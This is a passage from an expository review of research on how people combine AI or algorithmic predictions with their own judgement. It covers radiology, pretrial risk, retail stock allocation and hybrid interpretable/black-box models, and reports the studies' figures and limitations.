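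For each condition, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had definitely ruled the condition out, they also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

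The AI scored 0.85 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. This was better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the unaided radiologist's scored 0.88. The radiologists' judgements therefore contained information that the AI's prediction lacked, although most radiologists could also have scored higher by copying the AI.

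Access to the AI's predictions moved participants' probability estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18.3%. However, their average accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Seeing both had no detectable effect beyond their separate effects.

The 4.0% figure may slightly overstate the benefit of having the patient's history, because the panel of five had read it too. A radiologist who sees the same notes as the panel will tend to agree with it more, even when the notes are misleading. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but none of these was an independent test of what the patient had.

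The AI had little effect on average accuracy because gains and losses roughly cancelled. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Overall, 48% of radiologists did better on average with the AI. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

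A person who correctly combined the AI's prediction with her own judgement would not, on average, become less accurate for any range of predictions, because she could ignore an uninformative one. The losses in accuracy must therefore come from how radiologists used the predictions.

### Underweighting the AI and double counting the X-ray

To find out what they were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so that a probability of 60% becomes odds of 1.5:

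$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who updates correctly has $b = d = 1$ and judges that strength given what she has already seen. The model allows for two departures from this. In what the paper calls automation neglect, she underweights the AI relative to her own information, so $b$ is smaller than $d$. In signal dependence neglect, she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

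The version that fitted the data best included both errors, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. A version in which radiologists allowed fully for the overlap gave a $b$ of 0.53 and a $d$ of 1.02, but it fitted much worse. The evidence for underweighting is stronger than the evidence for the other error, because underweighting appears in both versions.

Ignoring the overlap can lead a radiologist to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and the AI gives this patient 25%. Taken alone, that triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. But the radiologist has looked at the X-ray and already thinks the probability is 60%. When an image looks that suspicious to her, the AI usually gives a much higher figure than 25%, so its prediction should make her less worried.

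If she treats the AI's prediction as independent and gives both sources full weight, she multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 3 and ends up at 82%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she goes from 60% to about 66%. Her estimate still moves in the wrong direction, but it stays closer to the right answer because she underweights the AI.

So the two errors partly offset each other in cases like this one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who weighs her own information correctly and only underweights the AI never makes a worse decision with it than without it, because she adjusts her judgement in the right direction but not far enough. This guarantee doesn't cover people who neglect the overlap. A hospital that told its radiologists to trust the AI more, without helping them allow for the overlap, could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse.

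The researchers also sorted cases by comparing the correct update with the one a radiologist would make if she treated the AI as independent. Errors are in percentage points of probability.

| Update that ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct update | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but larger than the correct update | 52.4% | +3.2 |
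| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

These changes, weighted by their shares, come to about +0.2 points, which fits the finding that the AI made no difference on average. The pattern supports the explanation, but the fitted model predicts the wrong sizes, such as an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first row. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't register this part of the analysis in advance, though they did register the main comparisons.

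When two sources share evidence, the more accurate one should in theory get more weight. For most of the radiologists that was the AI, yet most favoured their own judgement. If all of them had moved towards the AI by the same fraction, an 18.3% reduction in the gap would mean a weight of advice of about 0.18. The planner's ideal weight was 0.74 or more. Her numbers aren't the radiologists', who also had clinical histories in half of the conditions, but 0.18 still seems too low for someone who is less accurate than the AI and is reading the same image.

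Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from theory. They model a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. How much the AI adds to what the person already knows is one of the two main factors in whether it helps, and a hospital that compares products only by accuracy would miss it.

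Feature transparency did not prevent these errors. The researchers told every radiologist that the algorithm used only the X-ray, so they could all have known that it lacked the clinical history. Because every radiologist was told, the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without the disclosure. But it does suggest that a list of inputs isn't enough, because radiologists can't learn from it how often they and the AI misread the same X-ray in the same way, which they need to know to combine their readings with the AI's.

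### Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's

Many researchers recommend that people make their own prediction before seeing the machine's answer, so that it can't anchor theirs. For example, a doctor would write down her reading before she sees the risk score.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) studied this arrangement in a task based on US pretrial hearings. Participants read a description of a defendant and estimated the risk that the defendant, if released, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. In an earlier experiment on the same task, the most accurate participants were those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise their own.

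Noti and Chen reanalysed the data from those participants. Participants' first prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases, and more accurate in 36%. When people had started out more accurate than the algorithm, seeing its prediction made their predictions less accurate 32% of the time, so answering first doesn't always stop people from abandoning a better answer.

Making a prediction first may also make people too attached to it. In Noti and Chen's new experiment, people who always saw the algorithm's prediction after making their own moved only about a third of the way towards it. On a score where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.770, compared with 0.719 for people without advice and about 0.80 for the algorithm alone. They would have done better by copying the algorithm, as would most of the radiologists. But every group in this experiment answered first, so the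 results can't show whether people would have moved further if they had seen the algorithm's prediction first.

People's first answers also soon become less independent of the algorithm. Over 50 defendants, the distribution of first predictions came to be much closer to the algorithm's in the group that always saw advice than in the group that never saw any (a difference of 0.32 compared with 0.92). This is only indirect evidence of correlated errors, because people can use a similar range of numbers to the algorithm without making the same mistakes about the same defendants. Still, it resembles what happened when people learned the apartment formula and started to price apartments as the formula did.

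Order mattered less in the radiology experiment, which tested a different kind of order. Agarwal and colleagues varied the sequence in which radiologists read blocks of patients with and without the AI's predictions, and found no effect on diagnostic quality. Radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the screen. They moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but showed no sign of remembering it in a later session. This offers some reassurance to hospitals whose radiologists alternate between working with and without the AI, but it doesn't settle whether radiologists should write down a diagnosis before the software displays one for the same patient.

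### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Software could withhold advice in cases where it would make people's predictions worse. Noti and Chen trained a second model to decide when to show the algorithm's prediction. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without advice. The second model used the details of the case, the person's prediction and the algorithm's prediction to estimate whether the algorithm's would be closer to the outcome.

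Noti and Chen then tested it on Mechanical Turk with 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants. Everyone first made a prediction without advice. One group never saw advice and one always did. A third saw it when the second model expected it to help, which was in 37% of cases, and a fourth saw it on randomly chosen cases. For a fifth group, Noti and Chen used the known outcomes to show advice only when it was more accurate than the person. No real system could do this, but it gives an upper limit.

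| When people saw advice | Score | How far they moved towards it | Violators they missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 | 42% | 38% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 0.77 | 44% | 39% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 | 51% | 23% |
| When it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 | 38% | 20% |

People made better predictions with selective advice than with constant advice, but still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone. Selective advice also influenced them much more. Most of that influence seems to come from showing advice less often, since people moved almost as far towards advice that appeared at random. Perhaps they paid more attention to advice because it was unusual, or took its appearance as a sign that they had made a mistake. Inferring a mistake would be reasonable when a good model determines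 when advice appears, but it would mislead people who saw advice at random.

The selective group also missed the most violators, probably because of how Noti and Chen trained their model. If a person estimates the risk at 50% and the algorithm at 30%, the algorithm is closer to the outcome when the defendant doesn't violate the terms of release, and the person is closer when the defendant does. About 70% of the defendants in the data did not violate them, so the lower of two predictions is usually more accurate. A model that learns when the algorithm will be closer will therefore tend to show the algorithm's prediction when it is lower than the person's. People then revise their estimates downwards, which produces fewer false alarms but more missed violators.

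The choice of score matters for the same reason. On the scores in the table, which use squared errors, selective advice improved on constant advice by 0.011, a real but modest gain, and there was no synergy. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, on which the selective group showed apparent synergy, beating the algorithm by 0.622 to about 0.60, but this score rewards extreme answers. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an answer of 0% earns 0.70 on average, while the accurate answer of 30% earns 0.58. Squared-error scores don't have this fault. The last row of the table shows that synergy is possible in this task if software can time its advice well enough.

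A company using this method should train the model on what the company's own mistakes cost. For the planner, running out of a bag may cost more than having a few left over. Software that mostly interrupted her to lower her forecasts would then be unhelpful, even if it made her more accurate on average.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues propose that either the AI or a radiologist should decide each case, and that radiologists should seldom decide with the AI's help. The AI alone did better than assisted radiologists when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and unassisted radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. Software could use the AI's predicted probability to assign each case to the AI or to a radiologist.

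They used the experimental data for airspace opacity to calculate the best division of cases between people and the AI for different costs of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss costs enough, people should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case without AI, this division would reduce the cost of wrong decisions and save $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per patient.

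These are projections, because nobody in the experiment worked under such a system. Radiologists who knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently. The calculation also handles each condition separately, while a real X-ray may be clear for one condition and doubtful for another, so someone would still have to look at it.

Combining the two opinions in software is also untested in practice. The combination that scored 0.88 used probabilities that radiologists had given without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists knew that a formula would combine their probability with the AI's, some might exaggerate their own to get the result they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question to later research.

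They also suggest training. If radiologists combined the sources correctly, showing them the AI's prediction would be best in many more cases. To prepare, the participants read about the AI's accuracy and looked at fifty X-rays with its predictions. But the researchers don't describe showing them the panel's diagnoses for those patients, and without such answers radiologists can't learn where the AI tends to go wrong or how often its mistakes coincide with their own. Seeing similar cases with the true answers seemed to help people in the study by Chen and colleagues. A trial that gave radiologists the same kind of practice would show whether they can learn to correct for the overlap, or whether hospitals have to account for it when they decide how radiologists use the AI.

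## Systems that give a black-box prediction and an explicit one together

Agarwal and colleagues proposed dividing cases between a machine and a radiologist. Software can also divide them between two models, with an explicit model deciding some and a black box deciding the rest. Engineers have tested such systems mostly on stored data, where nobody acts on the result. These tests measure how much accuracy a company loses as it lets the explicit model decide more cases, but not whether the planner would order better with both models on her screen.

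### A rule list beside a black box

Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, start with a black box that someone has already trained, and leave it unchanged. They then fit a companion rule list, a short, ordered list of if-then rules, to work alongside it. At the handbag company, the first rule might be "if next week has a holiday and the store sold more than 15 bags last week, the bag will sell out". Each case then goes through these steps:

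1. The software checks the case against the first rule.
2. If the case fits, the user can take the rule's answer, which comes with its reason, or the black box's answer, which doesn't.
3. If the case doesn't fit, the software tries the next rule.
4. The black box decides any case that the rules in use don't catch.

The most accurate rules come first. A user who goes further down the list gets more answers with reasons, but usually more errors too. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a list for judging customers' credit.

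| Rules in use | Cases that the rules decide | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| First rule | 40% | 0.2% |
| First two rules | 70% | 0.3% |
| Whole list | 100% | 2.8% |

The first two rules are nearly as accurate as the black box on the cases they catch. If the losses are percentage points, the last 30% of cases account for 2.5 of the 2.8 points, which means the rules make about 8 more errors per 100 of those cases than the black box. A credit officer would probably want a reason most for these difficult cases, where using a rule to provide one loses the most accuracy.

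To fit the list, the software needs a score that doesn't depend on how far down a particular user will go. Pan and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of cases that the rules decide, and use the area under the curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the share of cases that the rules decide, and $A(t)$ is the combined accuracy of the rules and the black box at that share. The score is therefore the average accuracy over all possible shares. In the credit illustration, the score would be about 0.6 points below the accuracy of the black box alone.

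The software first collects candidate rules, each with two conditions and covering at least 5% of the cases. It starts with a list of three and tries 50,000 random changes, each of which adds, removes, swaps or replaces a rule. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, though fewer as the search goes on, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre list. A penalty for each extra rule keeps the list short.

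Pan and colleagues compared their companion rule lists with rule lists from two other methods that ignore the black box during fitting. When they paired each list with a random forest, the companion lists had the best average score on seven of eight datasets, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points. A company that already has a good rule list could probably pair it with its black box and score almost as well as it would with a companion list.

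One of the published lists predicts whether a child will commit delinquent acts. Its first rule covers 83.7% of the children, and on these the rule and the black box are both right 93.3% of the time. The last rule covers only 2.6% of the children. It is right on 52.4% of them, while the black box is right on 71.4%, so a user has little reason to go that far down the list.

The first rule also shows that people can spot likely errors in a rule they can read. It predicts no delinquency for children whose friends have never broken into a car or building and who have been attacked with a weapon. It is hard to believe that more than four in five of the children had been attacked, so the "yes" and "no" answers to that question were probably reversed in the data or the table. A consistent reversal wouldn't hurt the software's accuracy, but a social worker who applied the printed rule by hand would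 make wrong predictions for many children. She couldn't see the same reversal in the random forest's data.

### Learning which model should get which case

In most earlier hybrid models, the designer chose in advance which cases the rules would decide. Pan and colleagues leave that choice to the user. A third option is to train another model to choose, as Pisztora and Li (2024) do in *Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees*. The company sets the share of cases that must get an explicit answer, say 60%, and a model called the allocator picks which 60%. The guarantee in the title applies to this share, not to accuracy.

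Pisztora and Li train the explicit model and the black box separately on the same data. They then rank past cases by how suitable each is for the explicit model. Cases that only the explicit model gets right come first, followed by cases that both get right, cases that both get wrong, and finally cases that only the black box gets right. The ranking uses one formula:

$$r = 2s_e - s_b - \sigma(l_e - l_b)$$

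Here $s_e$ is 1 if the explicit model is right and 0 if wrong, and $s_b$ is the same for the black box. The losses $l_e$ and $l_b$ measure the size of each model's error, and $\sigma$ maps their difference to a value between 0 and 1. The four groups therefore never overlap, and the losses only determine the order within each group.

Suppose a black box and an explicit model, the sales average, each forecast whether each of 100 bags will sell out. Both are right on 62 bags, only the black box on 18, only the average on 8, and neither on 12. Alone, the black box scores 80 and the average 70. An allocator that always picked a correct forecast when there was one would score 88. It could use the average for the 8 bags that only the average gets right and for the 74 on which both models are right or both are wrong, so 82% of the forecasts would come from the explicit model without losing accuracy.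 If it also used the average for 8 of the 18 bags that only the black box gets right, 90% of the forecasts would come from the average and the score would still match the black box's 80.

No one can know in advance which model will be right, so Pisztora and Li trained their allocator to estimate each case's rank from the facts of the case and the two models' predictions. On average across 31 datasets, its improvement over a random allocator was 37% of a perfect allocator's.

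They report that the pair kept its performance while explaining 74% of cases on average, but the 74% appears to count settings rather than cases. They varied the share of cases that had to get an explicit answer from 0% to 100%, and the pair did at least as well as the better of its two models at 74% of these settings. The largest share at which the pair still reached its best accuracy averaged 64%. A company that accepts 95% of the better model's performance could have explicit answers for 94% of cases on average.

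The results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one banking dataset, the pair was most accurate when the explicit model decided every case, so the black box was unnecessary. On a dataset of eye movements, the pair kept its best accuracy only while the explicit model decided up to about 31% of cases. The pair was more accurate than either of its models at 20% of settings on average, but most of those settings came from a handful of datasets.

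At roughly two thirds of the settings, the system ignored the facts of each case and gave the explicit model the cases on which the two predictions were closest. This works because when the models agree, the choice between them hardly affects accuracy.

It also means a planner would get less out of the system than she might expect from the percentages. She gets a forecast she can understand when the models agree, but when they disagree she tends to get the black box's figure without a reason, and those are the weeks when she most needs help deciding whether to overrule it. She may not even know that they disagree, since the allocator picks one forecast for each case.

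### What an explicit model costs on its own

A company needs two models only if the explicit one is too inaccurate to use alone, and in some tasks it is accurate enough. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 nonviolent criminal cases in which a judge had to either release the defendant without conditions or set bail. They built a score from the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates.

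| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Jung and colleagues score defendants by age and missed court dates. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date gets 12 points, and a 40-year-old with the same record gets 8. If judges released everyone below 10.5 without bail, the 23-year-old would have to post bail and the 40-year-old would not. Jung and colleagues estimate that this policy would release 84% of defendants without bail instead of 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest that used 64 facts about each case did almost exactly as well as the score.

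These figures are partly estimates, because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. Judges may also have detained some people for good reasons that the records don't contain. Jung and colleagues tested how much the estimated rate would change if a hidden fact doubled or halved a defendant's odds of failing to appear, and it typically moved by only about half a percentage point.

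Jung and colleagues built similar scores for 22 other datasets by selecting a few features, fitting weights to them and rounding the weights to whole numbers. On these datasets, the random forest had an average AUC of 92%, compared with 87% for scores with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The simple scores did about as well as a logistic regression on all the features, so most of their disadvantage seems to come from leaving out complicated patterns. The datasets didn't include tasks such as image recognition, where a short points score would probably do much worse.

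They also explain why simple scores can come so close. Dropping features and rounding weights changes each case's score a little, which they treat as adding random noise to the scores of a fuller model. If the scores and the noise follow normal distributions, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the fuller model's scores among cases with the same outcome. If the fuller model has an AUC of 0.90, the simple score has 0.85 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 0.82 when $\gamma$ is 1. Jung and colleagues call performance comparable as long as $\gamma$ is no more than 1. A drop from 0.90 to 0.82 might be acceptable for choosing which customers to phone, but it would worry a hospital.

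The accuracy lost by using an explicit model also depends on how accuracy is measured. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared explicit and black-box models for identifying students at risk of failing and for estimating house values. Overall accuracy was similar, but the black boxes did better on precision in the top 25%, the share of correct predictions among the highest-ranked quarter of cases. That measure matters more to a school that can afford tutoring for only a quarter of its students.

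Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models by asking them to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Participants did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes. When they saw a decision tree, they often named the feature at the top of the diagram even if another mattered more. A company that accepts lower accuracy to get an interpretable model should therefore check that its staff can understand it.

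Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, compares the profit from black-box targeting with the profit from rules that fit in a sentence. The data come from an electronics retailer that sent a $10 coupon to half of 176,961 households in 2003. Because the retailer chose the households at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any rule for choosing who gets a coupon. The best three-clause rule sends one to customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the last two years but spent little in spring, and to anyone who spent little during last year's holiday promotion.

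| Who gets a coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.42 |
| Three-clause rule that imitates the black box | $2.59 |
| Three-clause rule fitted directly to the data | $2.80 |
| Best black box | $3.03 |

The direct rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less than the best black box, though this estimate is uncertain. Once a rule has more than three clauses, its profit isn't statistically distinguishable from the black box's. The direct rule did about as well as two other black-box methods, which earned $2.78 and $2.70.

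Zhang advises fitting the rule directly to the data instead of simplifying a black box, and he proves that this is at least as profitable under his assumptions. The measured gap of 21 cents probably exaggerates the advantage, because he fitted the direct rule on 80% of the data, whereas for the simplified rule he used 40% to train the black box and another 40% to simplify it. Pan and colleagues also fit rules that don't approximate the black box, although their fitting takes the black box's accuracy into account.

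The direct rule and the black box each choose about 18% of customers, but they share only about a third of their choices (6.3% of all customers). Zhang reports that the two policies agree on 75.9% of customers, but two unrelated lists of this size would agree on about 70%. Similar profits can therefore come from largely different choices, so a combination might earn more than either policy, unless the lists differ mostly by chance.

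### People who see several machine judgements

Hurricane forecasters already use AI, physics simulations and blends of the two. But experiments that give the same person both a real black-box model and an explicit one, and then score the person's decisions, are hard to find. The handbag company supplied only one model for each decision. In the apartment experiments, the hidden model was as explicit as the visible one.

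Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business. For each prediction, participants saw a companion rule and a black box, with the estimated accuracy of each, and chose which they would use. About 80% accepted the rule when its accuracy was up to 4% lower than the black box's. Acceptance fell by about 20 points when the rule's accuracy was 5% lower. When it was 25% lower, at least 30% still preferred the rule.

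Nobody in the survey had to act on a prediction, so it measured what people prefer, not how well they decide. Following some of those preferences would lead to many more mistakes. If the black box is right on 80 bags in 100, a rule with 25% lower accuracy is right on 60, and the rule would have to help the planner a great deal in some other way to justify the 20 extra mistakes.

The remaining evidence is indirect, because the people studied saw several judgements of the same kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the details. Within each half, some people also got a written explanation with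 each verdict, but none of the verdicts came from an explicit model.

Each person judged 16 cars, and three automotive experts considered the overall verdict right on 12 of them. In the table below, the first and third columns are shares of all decisions. The middle column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often people were right when they overruled the AI.

| Advice on the screen | Overruled the AI | Right when overruling | Final answers right |
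|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 35% | 31% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and parts | 30% | 30% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 31% | 32% | 63.9% |
| Overall verdict and parts, all explained | 26% | 34% | 66.9% |

The richer displays raised accuracy mainly because people overruled the AI less often. The AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time, so overruling it at random would have been right 25% of the time. Participants did better than that, so they had some idea of when the AI was wrong. But they needed to be right more than 50% of the time when they overruled it to score higher than the AI, and no display brought them near that.

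The gain from explanations was statistically significant in the test Mishra and colleagues preregistered (p = 0.025), but the gain from splitting the advice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.074).

Splitting the advice changed behaviour only when the two parts agreed. On those cars, people who saw the parts accepted 80.0% of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 70.8% for people who didn't. They also overruled fewer of its wrong verdicts, 25.0% compared with 37.5%. When the parts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference, although Mishra and colleagues had expected visible disagreement to prompt people to look harder at the car.

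They had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. People who took agreement as a good sign were therefore responding to something that had no bearing on whether the verdict was right. Outside the experiment, agreement often is informative, as it was for the planner and the machine when their errors were independent. The experiment therefore shows that agreement reassures people, but not that they would be wrong to feel reassured elsewhere.

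Agreement between sources is less reassuring the more their errors overlap. The same language model judged both the photographs and the details, so both verdicts could reflect its mistaken ideas about car prices. The planner should be similarly cautious when her two models agree, because both use past sales.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that software could show both predictions only when they disagree. At first, planners would lose the reassurance of seeing the two figures match. After a few weeks, though, they would learn that a single figure means agreement, and the reassurance would return.

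### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found a stronger response to disagreement. In the first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. Some also saw the judgement of another worker who had read the same review without the AI's help. The researchers varied how often this worker agreed with the AI, from 30% of reviews to about 77%.

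People who saw a second opinion from a peer followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Both changes tended to be larger when the peer disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly. People took longer to decide and felt more confident about the decisions they got right.

In the group with the most disagreement, the second opinions could not have been very accurate. A peer who agrees with the AI on 6 of the 20 reviews can be right on at most 11, the 6 shared answers and the 5 the AI got wrong. At least 9 of the 14 disagreements must therefore challenge a correct answer. Lu and colleagues also conclude that second opinions helped less than they might have because they so often contradicted correct AI predictions.

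An explicit model that is weaker than the black box would have the same problem. In the example with 100 bags, the sales average disagrees with the black box on 26 and is right on only 8 of those. A planner who became more sceptical of the black box at every disagreement would be misled more often than helped. But unlike a peer's one-word verdict, the average has inputs she can check. The second-opinion experiments can't show whether people use those inputs to separate real warnings from false alarms.

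In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI and others that it came from a person. The label made no real difference. This gives some reason to expect people to respond similarly to an explicit model's forecast, at least if they look only at the answer.

Disagreement may have mattered here and not in the used-car experiment because the overall verdict on each car already took the photographs and details into account, so people could assume that the AI had settled the conflict. The AI had never seen the peer's opinion about the film review, so participants had to resolve any conflict themselves. If so, a planner would respond more to a sales average that is separate from the black box than to one she believes the black box already includes. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in task and participants.

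The third experiment let people ask for a second opinion whenever they wanted one. Across all 336 participants, the pattern was similar to before, except that decisions did not take longer. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the peer usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, this comparison is weaker than one between random groups, even though Lu and colleagues looked for comparable people in the group without second opinions. Still, an explicit model that the planner opens when she has doubts may serve her better than one that is always on the screen.

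### Causal diagrams

Some explicit models describe causes. A causal diagram shows variables as boxes, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the planner's case, one arrow might run from "rival shop closes" to "more visitors" and another from "more visitors" to "more sales". She can use the three-week average to forecast next week's sales, but only with a causal model could she predict the effect of running a promotion. This makes causal diagrams an attractive addition to a black box, provided people can use them.

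Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) point out in *How causal information affects decisions* that researchers had mostly tested computer-learned causal models on whether they recover the true causes, rather than on whether they help people decide. Zheng and colleagues warn that more information may not have the intended effect when people have to combine it with what they already believe.

Earlier experiments with people largely avoided this difficulty. According to *Less is more*, they focused on small diagrams about unfamiliar subjects, such as which fertiliser makes a plant bloom, so participants had no beliefs of their own to reconcile with the diagram. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) cite recent evidence that in familiar situations, causal information can lead to worse decisions than no information at all. The reason was not yet known,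 and they set out to investigate it using decisions about health and personal finance. An experienced planner faces a familiar situation every week, so a diagram that helps a new employee might distract her.

People may understand a diagram better if they can experiment with it. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) used a causal diagram as its predictive model. Users could change the value in one box and watch the effect travel along the arrows to the prediction. Eighteen people without special training tried both this tool and SHAP, a popular method of feature-based explanation. They made 47% fewer changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome with the diagram than with SHAP, suggesting that they had learned which variables mattered.

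This tests understanding, but in the apartment experiments, understanding the model better didn't help people catch its mistakes. The studies of causal information also don't show how people would use a diagram next to a black-box prediction that contradicts it.

A company could test this directly and inexpensively by having planners write down their own forecasts for past weeks, then randomly assigning each planner to see the black box's forecast, the explicit model's, both, or a fixed blend of the two. Comparing the planners who see both forecasts with those who see only the black box's would show what the explicit model adds, and comparing them with those who see the blend would show whether people can weigh the two forecasts better than a formula can.

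## Field experiments in a retail company and a court

Wrong answers in the laboratory experiments harmed nobody, but researchers have also varied what people see while making decisions with real consequences. At Tapestry, the company behind the handbag example, employees decided how much stock to send to each store with help from either an explicit model or a pattern-based one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made bail decisions with or without an explicit risk score.

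### Two forecasts at Tapestry

Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of their decisions, they saw a recommendation from the three-week weighted average, and for the other half, one from the learned model. Brown reports that both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements.

DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the learned model than from the average. Stores also ran out of stock less often, sold more items and earned more revenue when allocators worked with the learned model rather than the average.

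The two models performed at a similar level, so the researchers attribute the worse results to the overruling. For example, suppose either model would get 80 of 100 shipments right, and an allocator gets half right when she overrules it. If she overrules 10 recommendations without knowing which are wrong, 77 shipments will be right. If she overrules 40, only 68 will be. The model that is overruled more often then leads to worse results, even though both are equally accurate. If the allocators' own figures had been better than the model's, overruling it would have helped the company.

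### Stories that justify overruling a model

The result surprised DeStefano and colleagues, because earlier research had led them to expect people to prefer a model they could understand. To explain it, they held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers.

One proposed explanation is overconfident troubleshooting, in which a person rejects a readable model's recommendation because she believes she understands a complex process better than she does. When the average produced a surprising figure, allocators examined how it had been calculated. They often made up a story connecting the inputs to the output, then overruled the model because of it. The learned model gave them much less information from which to build such a story.

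Suppose a store sold 18, 12 and 10 bags in the last three weeks. The recommendation based on the average is 15, but the allocator had expected to send 20. She remembers that it snowed in the week with 10 sales, decides that the snow made the recommendation too low, and sends 20. She may be right about the snow, but it doesn't justify 5 extra bags. If the store would have sold 15 that week in good weather, the average would rise only from 14.6 to 15.6.

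Useful checking also starts with the inputs. The planner who recognised that 8 of last week's sales went to a single hotel could work out how much this changed the forecast. Software could ask allocators to correct an input instead of typing a new total, and then recalculate the forecast. The allocator who blamed the snow would then see the forecast change by one bag. She would still need somewhere to enter news that affects none of the inputs, such as a rival shop closing. Some allocators would probably learn to adjust the inputs until they got the total they wanted.

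The interviews make overconfident troubleshooting plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers already knew the result when they looked for an explanation. An allocator who overruled the average out of habit could also have thought of a reason only when asked.

### Trust in the colleagues who helped build it

DeStefano and colleagues call the other explanation social proofing the algorithm. Social proof is the tendency of people in unclear situations to follow others who seem to know more. The allocators couldn't question the learned model's reasoning, so they relied on the fact that respected peers, who shared their knowledge and experience, had helped to develop and test it.

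Colleagues' involvement is a sensible reason to trust a model somewhat, since people who know the stores would probably notice absurd forecasts during testing. But, like a good track record, it can't help an allocator pick out the bad forecasts. If shoppers' habits changed and the model became less accurate, she would still have the same reason to accept its recommendations. Accepting more recommendations improved results at Tapestry, but the experiment doesn't show whether allocators would have stopped trusting a less trustworthy model.

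### What the comparison isolates

The two models differed in other ways besides whether allocators could follow them. The learned model was more complex, used more data and had the support of colleagues. Any of these differences could have made allocators more willing to accept its recommendations.

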